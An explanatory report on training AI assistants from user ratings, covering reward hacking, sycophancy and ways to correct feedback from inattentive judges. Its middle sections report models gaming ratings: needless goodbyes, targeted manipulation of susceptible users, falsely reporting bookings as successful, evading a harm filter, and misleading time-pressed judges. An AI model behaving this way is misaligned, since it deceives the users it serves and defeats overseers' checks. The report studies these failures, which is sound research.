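The company also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if it measured satisfaction well. If it had used return visits as the measure, the flattering version would have passed, since users did keep coming back.

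### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta has published a direct test of this kind of reward. Users of its assistant can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the assistant may do both.

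The team took a million replies, labelled each by whether it had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict the label. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from paid annotators' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

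| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, not from the users in the test. The safety violation rate also rose, from 11.4% to about 13% in both new versions. The moderate version's gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

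The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye each time.

These goodbyes probably contributed little to the result. Hearts are rare, at about one per 1,000 replies. In a million replies, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" about 20,800 more times. If those replies were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the extra 280. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and the change Han and colleagues noticed most was a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship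 support and casual companionship, where people may want a cheerful tone.

Han and colleagues saw obvious hacking only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. But even the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The team suggested rewarding a reply for hearts only if it also scores well on helpfulness, but left this for future work.

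### Who gives ratings

Other kinds of rating are rare too. *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 study of a programming assistant called Cider Chat, found that 372 developers rated about 0.6% of its replies over nine weeks. BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot, got positive reactions about 4% of the time. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that people may react only to the best and worst replies.

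Users who rate answers can differ from those who don't, as with surveys on social media. If satisfied users press thumbs-up three times as often after a flattering answer as after a candid one, the flattering answer will get more thumbs-up even if it satisfies somewhat fewer people.

Dividing each rating by the chance that the user would leave one would correct this, but the developer doesn't know that chance, because a satisfied user who stays silent looks the same as an indifferent one.

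*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites an estimate that the plain average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from a system's true quality. The paper tests statistical models meant to correct this error by estimating how likely people are to leave feedback on each topic. The tests used simulated ratings, so the true average was known. When ratings were sparse, every version that started from weak assumptions about how people rate still missed that average by 22 to 33 points.

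### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

Experiments can avoid the selection problem by asking everyone for a rating. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% under an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

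*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, and one agreed with users even when they were wrong. In a standard test, a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

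The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. They rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on their emails from one of the versions, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality.

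A company choosing between these versions by user ratings would have rejected the most accurate one. The ratings also would have given it no reason to avoid the version that nearly always gave in. Naveed and Fain caution that they measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, and that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed. People may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could fix the problem by changing its tone.

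*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, to personal and work conflicts. Quality ratings peaked at neutral or mildly affirming replies and fell as replies became more sycophantic. Warmth ratings mostly followed the same pattern, but in conflicts about personal relationships they rose again for the most sycophantic replies.

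These averages suggest that training on everyone's ratings would produce a mildly agreeable assistant, not an extreme flatterer. But a product collects ratings only from users who choose to give them, and a chat assistant can give different people different answers.

### When only a few users reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a minority of users reward bad answers. They simulated the users with language models because collecting ratings from real people over many rounds would have been expensive and possibly unethical. In each round, a small model with ordinary safety training talked to these simulated users. The researchers then trained it on its highest-rated conversations as thumbs-up examples and its lowest-rated as thumbs-down.

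When all users gave better ratings to harmful answers, the model learned to give harmful answers within a few rounds. That isn't very surprising, since the researchers had designed the ratings that way. More importantly, when only 2% of users discussing personal problems rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to do so with those users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

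Each conversation contained clues about the user, so the model could treat susceptible users differently and earn high ratings from both them and the other 98%. If it had been forced to treat everyone alike, the majority's ratings would have outweighed those of the susceptible users. The susceptible users' backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent on the assistant, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that description.

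Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no variant worked reliably. In one setting, the assistant tried and failed to book travel for users, and without the filter it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. In other settings, the filter recognised harmful answers well, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline answers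 that the filter let through.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. An audit of real conversations would be more likely to detect the harm, but at that rate a random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. Checking equal numbers from every group, as Sophos does with its categories of alert, works only if the developer knows what the groups are.

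The experiment shows what a model can learn in training if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic and say their simulated ratings are plausible only for certain minorities of real users. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

### Ratings of Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It looked for what it calls disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a judgement that wasn't their own or act against their own values. The study warns that people who rate conversations are not typical users, and that problematic conversations may be more common among rated ones than in ordinary traffic.

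Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, and these users often expressed regret. Users therefore seem to mark down harm that they notice, while someone who has come to believe something false sees no reason to complain.

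The study can't show that the risky answers caused the good ratings, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

The researchers also tested a standard preference model, which Anthropic uses in training to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and used the model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so the model didn't share the bias in the raw ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The researchers conclude that training on momentary satisfaction may not be enough, and recommend directly scoring how answers affect users' independence.

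### Feedback in ordinary conversation

Users who never press a rating button still react to answers, by writing "that's wrong" or rephrasing their question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines such messages in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained some feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

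Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS went to users who were trying to get past a model's safety rules and thanked it when it complied.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether this feedback could improve a model. The table shows results for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, trained on LMSYS conversations. GPT-4 graded both tests, and higher scores are better. A stronger model wrote the new answers.

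| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Promote praised answers, suppress criticised ones | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.37 | 28.9 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| The same, written with the user's complaint in view | 6.68 | 24.5 |

Training on praise and criticism alone did not improve the score on the first test and lowered it on the second. Using the content of the complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already say what they want in the harder requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

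Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest and that the problem is the grading. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to revise them. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without help and 96% when it saw a comment explaining the error. The smaller model's rate rose from 43% to 78%. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down does, gave about a third of the improvement.

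On complaints from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of the issues when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. This comparison is less convincing, because a model given a complaint is bound to be better at addressing it, whether or not the user was right. The automatic check on these cases also agreed poorly with human reviewers.

The researchers then picked out the real cases where only the revision that used the complaint resolved the issue, and asked another language model which revision was better. When the larger model wrote the revisions, the judge chose the one that resolved the issue only 34% of the time. It tended to favor changes in style over corrections to content. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that better grading would reverse Liu and colleagues' results.

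## Experiments with hurried or inattentive judges, and ways to correct their feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which they knew both how much time people had to judge a language model's work and which judgements were wrong. Nobody knew both in the live systems described so far. Wen's team asked people to judge the model's work under a time limit, before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with a reward model of people's judgements.

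### Three minutes to check an answer

In the first task, the model got a question about a story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

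In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could write and run their own tests. In both tasks the researchers paid more for correct judgements, and they had already dropped candidates who were careless or agreed with everything.

The table shows how often people accepted wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

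| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in overall approval | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted verdicts on arguments like these | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

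People approved of more of the output after training, but accuracy hardly changed. In the second row, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. In the first row, the judges' own error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

The judges put in as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540). The output had become harder to judge, so the same effort caught fewer mistakes. A company that measured its operators' attention only once could therefore overestimate the quality of their later labels, even if nobody got more tired.

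The experiment does not directly test training on hurried feedback. Every judge worked under a time limit, so nobody knows how much better they would have done with more time. The training reward also came from sources other than these judges. In the first row, it came from people who were told to do their best with no time limit. In the programming task, it came from an automatic check that imitated the students' habit of writing two or three easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less.

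Much of the effect may also come from a fault in the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the software cut off each story after fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model could seldom work out the right answer. The reward model could not identify right answers because it never saw the story.

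Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training from the second row with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the full stories. They did not repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two settings. They still think training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead, but consider the published effect sizes inflated.

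Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges work with limited information too. This choice changes what the experiment is evidence for, but the original paper doesn't mention it. A reward model that can't see the story is like a judge who never opens it. In the three-number model, its examination probability is zero, and its default response depends on how convincing the argument sounds. Together, the original result and the rerun suggest that a model learns very little about the facts from a judge who can't check them, but may learn a good deal from one who can. Giving operators the relevant page of a patient's record might therefore help as much as giving them more time.

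### What disagreement reveals

A developer who has to rely on careless judges can try to identify them, which is easy if someone knows the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate judges' error rates without knowing the right answers, using only the judges' disagreements with one another.

A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose three analysts judge the same alerts, make their mistakes independently, and are as likely to err on a real threat as on a harmless one. Let e measure how far an analyst beats a coin toss, so that e = 0 for guessing and e = 1 for always being right (e is twice the accuracy, minus one). Then two analysts agree with probability

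agreement = (1 + e₁·e₂) / 2

Say Ann and Ben agree on 86% of alerts, Ann and Carl on 59%, and Ben and Carl on 58%. The products of each pair's e values must then be 0.72, 0.18 and 0.16. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of Ann's e, so her e is 0.9 and she is right 95% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, gives 90% for Ben and 60% for Carl.

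Dawid and Skene's full method lets each judge have a different error rate for each kind of answer. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each judge's reliability. It then guesses the answers again, giving reliable judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM.

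The assumption that mistakes are independent is likely to fail for tired operators, because they tend to share a default response. Suppose one alert in ten is real. Ann always judges correctly, while Ben and Carl close every alert without reading it. Ben and Carl agree with each other every time, and each agrees with Ann 90% of the time. The calculation above would give Ben and Carl an error rate of zero and Ann an error rate of 10%, so Ben's and Carl's responses would get the most weight.

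The method also requires several people to judge the same item. Having three analysts check every alert triples the work. In other settings, normally only one person sees each item, such as the doctor who receives an alert or the person who asked a chatbot a question.

### Finding attentive users by showing them a weaker answer

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. No one else sees the same pair, so disagreement between users can't be measured. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose having two different models, one known to be stronger, write the answers. A user who reads both should choose the stronger model's answer more than half the time, while a user who clicks at random will choose it half the time.

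Let μ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model deserves to win, and η the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Then

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η·(μ − 1/2)

This is the three-number model again, with η as the examination probability and a coin toss as the default response. If an attentive user would pick the stronger model 74% of the time and a given user picks it 62% of the time, that user's attentiveness is (0.62 − 0.5) ÷ (0.74 − 0.5), or 0.5.

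As with any log, these choices alone are not enough to separate attention from merit. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive, with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive, with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and already known. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen comparisons. Their method then uses EM to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, and combines that estimate with each user's choices to decide whom to keep.

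Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. When a user was paying attention, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, trained a language model on those users' choices, and counted how often it beat the untrained model. In four main tests, filtering raised the win rate by between one and six percentage points, even though it left less data to train on.

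The gain depended on how different the two models were. The last column shows what a filter could achieve given each user's true attentiveness.

| Stronger model deserves to win | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no stronger model to check a judge's choices against. Even a gap of 74% leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person's attention. Someone with η = 0.5 would pick the stronger model about 31 times in 50, but by chance could easily pick it 25 times, as expected from someone paying no attention, or 37 times, as expected from someone paying full attention.

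The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, but real users may not. A hurried user might always choose the longer answer, and would look very attentive if the stronger model also writes longer answers. A careful user might ask about an unusual subject on which the weaker model is better, and the filter would discard that user's choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users, or accounting for the subject of the question, when μ differs between people.

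More data can make up for random clicking, so it is also less harmful than an inattentive habit that biases the results. The filter offers less protection against such habits.

The method also assumes that a person's attentiveness never changes. Someone who makes half their choices in the morning with η = 0.9 and half late at night with η = 0.1 averages 0.5, and the filter has to keep or discard all of their choices. Cai and Li acknowledge that people may pay less attention to long, detailed answers than to short ones with a clear right or wrong. If everybody does this, removing the least attentive people doesn't solve the problem. Cai and Li propose estimating attention separately for each comparison, but have not yet built this.

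*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation, describes a system that chooses who should label each item based on people's past accuracy and their current mood and fatigue. The system produced fewer labelling errors than a version that ignored mood and fatigue. But the labellers were simulated and programmed to be less accurate when tired, so the result can't show how much fatigue affects real people. A real system would also need data on how tired its operators were, which many employees would not want their employer to have.

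Cai and Li's filter requires users only to compare two answers, but one of those answers comes from a weaker model. That is a minor drawback in a chat assistant, but in a hospital it would be hard to justify deliberately showing doctors worse advice. Cai and Li did not test the filter on real users or in a product that keeps learning from them.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

A more direct way to check attention is to plant an item with a known answer, as Clover does with wrong lines of code. Cai and Li rule this out for chat assistants, because users write their own questions and the company can't insert one. Airports can plant such items, and many already do.

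People who screen X-ray images of luggage have an unusually hard task because almost every bag is harmless. In an influential 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Real threats appear in well below 1% of bags, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Trained screeners and radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare.

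Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, and are quicker to answer that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare, and miss targets while their minds are elsewhere. Under either explanation, even a well-rested analyst could miss threats simply because they are rare.

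The effect also makes a system harder to improve as it gets better. Suppose the share of its suggestions that are wrong falls from 50% to 1%, and people miss errors at the rates Wolfe's team found. They would let through far fewer mistakes in total, 0.3% of all suggestions instead of 3.5%. But they would mislabel 30% of the remaining mistakes in the log, up from 7%, and the next version needs to learn from those mistakes.

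Airports respond with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately shows that the threat was fictional. It also records the share of these images that each screener catches. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

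A planted item measures attention well only if people treat it like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images containing planted items, and the screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others a gun lying on top of a purse, where no attacker would leave it. The share judged unrealistic was much higher for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%).

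Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fictional threats, but the researchers expect they would catch a smaller share of real ones. If they spotted every unrealistic image, for example, they must have caught about 82% of the others. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners with one another, because those who do better on fictional threats also do better on a certification test.

### Do planted items make people look harder?

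Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted trials can reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each did 250 trials without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In another round, the researchers added 50 planted trials and gave feedback on those. Some students got the planted trials in one block, and half of these trials contained a T. For the other students, the planted trials were scattered among the real ones and all contained a T.

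Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

The benefit was narrow. When students searched for either a T or an O, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets draw people's eyes towards similar shapes but don't make them check more of the display. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted items help by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

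A security centre that planted only password thefts might therefore make its analysts better at spotting password thefts but not other attacks. Their attention would then be more uneven, which is what spoils a ranking. Planting more items in the neglected categories might even out their attention, but none of these experiments tested that.

Earlier results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a 2007 study in which Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but it also caused more false alarms. People became readier to say "target" but no better at telling targets from harmless items. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) report that people did get better at telling them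 apart in two later studies, one of cytologists and one of baggage screeners.

Chen and Howe hoped to use planted cases in breast screening. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each scan and a third settles any disagreement. They simulated this with volunteers and simplified images, and compared it with using a single reader who was also shown many planted tumours. In their more realistic experiment, planted cases increased both the number of tumours found and the number of false alarms, with no convincing gain in accuracy. They advised against a clinical trial.

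The study compared planted cases with a second reader, not with a single reader working without them, so it doesn't show that planted cases are useless. Only seven pairs of volunteers did the initial reading in each experiment. But the method can take a lot of work. To raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, the researchers had to add about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. In the first experiment, people also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear with planted images, compared with 13.5 under the two-reader system.

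Planting fake alerts to keep operators attentive adds to the load of those who already get too many. A fake allergy warning could also lead a doctor to change a real prescription unless the software revealed the test in time. Measuring attention takes far fewer planted alerts than improving it does, and a developer could use the measurements to weight the logged responses, as search engines do with clicks.

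Airports have tested working screeners with planted threats for years, so this correction has had much more practical use than attentiveness filtering. However, the systems that Riz à Porta and colleagues describe use the results to assess and retrain screeners, not software. The detection experiments took place in laboratories, with targets far more common than real bombs.

### Asking again after the outcome

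Even an attentive person can't rate advice well before knowing how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution can't see the specifications, so she has to ask the chatbot. If it wrongly tells her that a set has 8K, she may leave the conversation happy and discover the mistake at home.

Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to her, one without it −1 and no purchase 0, and that no set in the shop has 8K. If the chatbot convinces her that a set has a 90% chance of having 8K, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If it tells her the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0. Training on her immediate rating would therefore reward the false answer. If she rates the chatbot after the television arrives, the false answer scores −1 and the truth scores 0.

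The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the consequences of the chatbot's advice, because waiting for real purchases would be slow and letting people act on bad advice might harm them. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the customer would buy and whether it would meet her needs, and then the judge rates the chatbot. In training, a language model also played the customer and the judge. The researchers trained one version on immediate ratings and another on ratings made after the simulated outcome.

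They then tested both versions on 200 people, who shopped from lists of products with hidden features. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it. The benefit score is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, and less if the buyer paid more than necessary.

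| Trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two versions almost the same, so a company comparing them by those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. The second version also did better on public tests of truthfulness, although the researchers had trained it only on shopping conversations.

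Even a customer who wasn't in a hurry would have been misled in this experiment, because the product's features were hidden. Wen's experiment with shortened stories also withheld information from the judge, and in both cases using a judge with better information improved the results.

Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its results don't depend on what the chatbot says will happen, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic. But a simulation that is consistently wrong would still train the chatbot to give bad advice. In the shopping tests, the simulation was unlikely to be wrong because the researchers had a complete table of every product's features. No such table exists for a patient or a computer network, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with long or complicated consequences.

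Simulating outcomes adds no work for the operator, while using real ones may require a second rating that many people would not bother to give. The researchers trained on a fixed set of simulated conversations, so they did not test what happens when a product keeps learning this way from its users.

### When the outcome is late, missing or unclear

Some outcomes take too long to arrive. By the time a bug surfaces in code that Composer wrote a month earlier, Cursor may have replaced that version of Composer more than a hundred times. The bug still shows that the code was bad, but it is less useful for correcting the current version, which may no longer make that mistake.

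Other outcomes are never observed. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing never learned whether they had passed up a suitable product. The benefit score doesn't capture this either, since it gives 0 to anyone who buys nothing, whether or not the shop had what they needed. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would have scored 0 and beaten the version trained on immediate ratings. Security centres have a similar problem when someone dismisses a real attack and nobody finds out, though an audit sample can reveal some of these cases.

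An outcome can also be hard to interpret. A patient may bleed because the doctor ignored a warning about two drugs, or because of the illness the drugs were treating. If ignoring a warning raises the risk of harm from 2% to 3%, a hospital would need about 3,800 patients whose doctors ignored it and 3,800 whose doctors heeded it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few alerts have that many cases. The two groups would probably also differ in risk from the start, making the comparison unfair, since a careful doctor ignores the warning when she judges that her patient can safely take both drugs.
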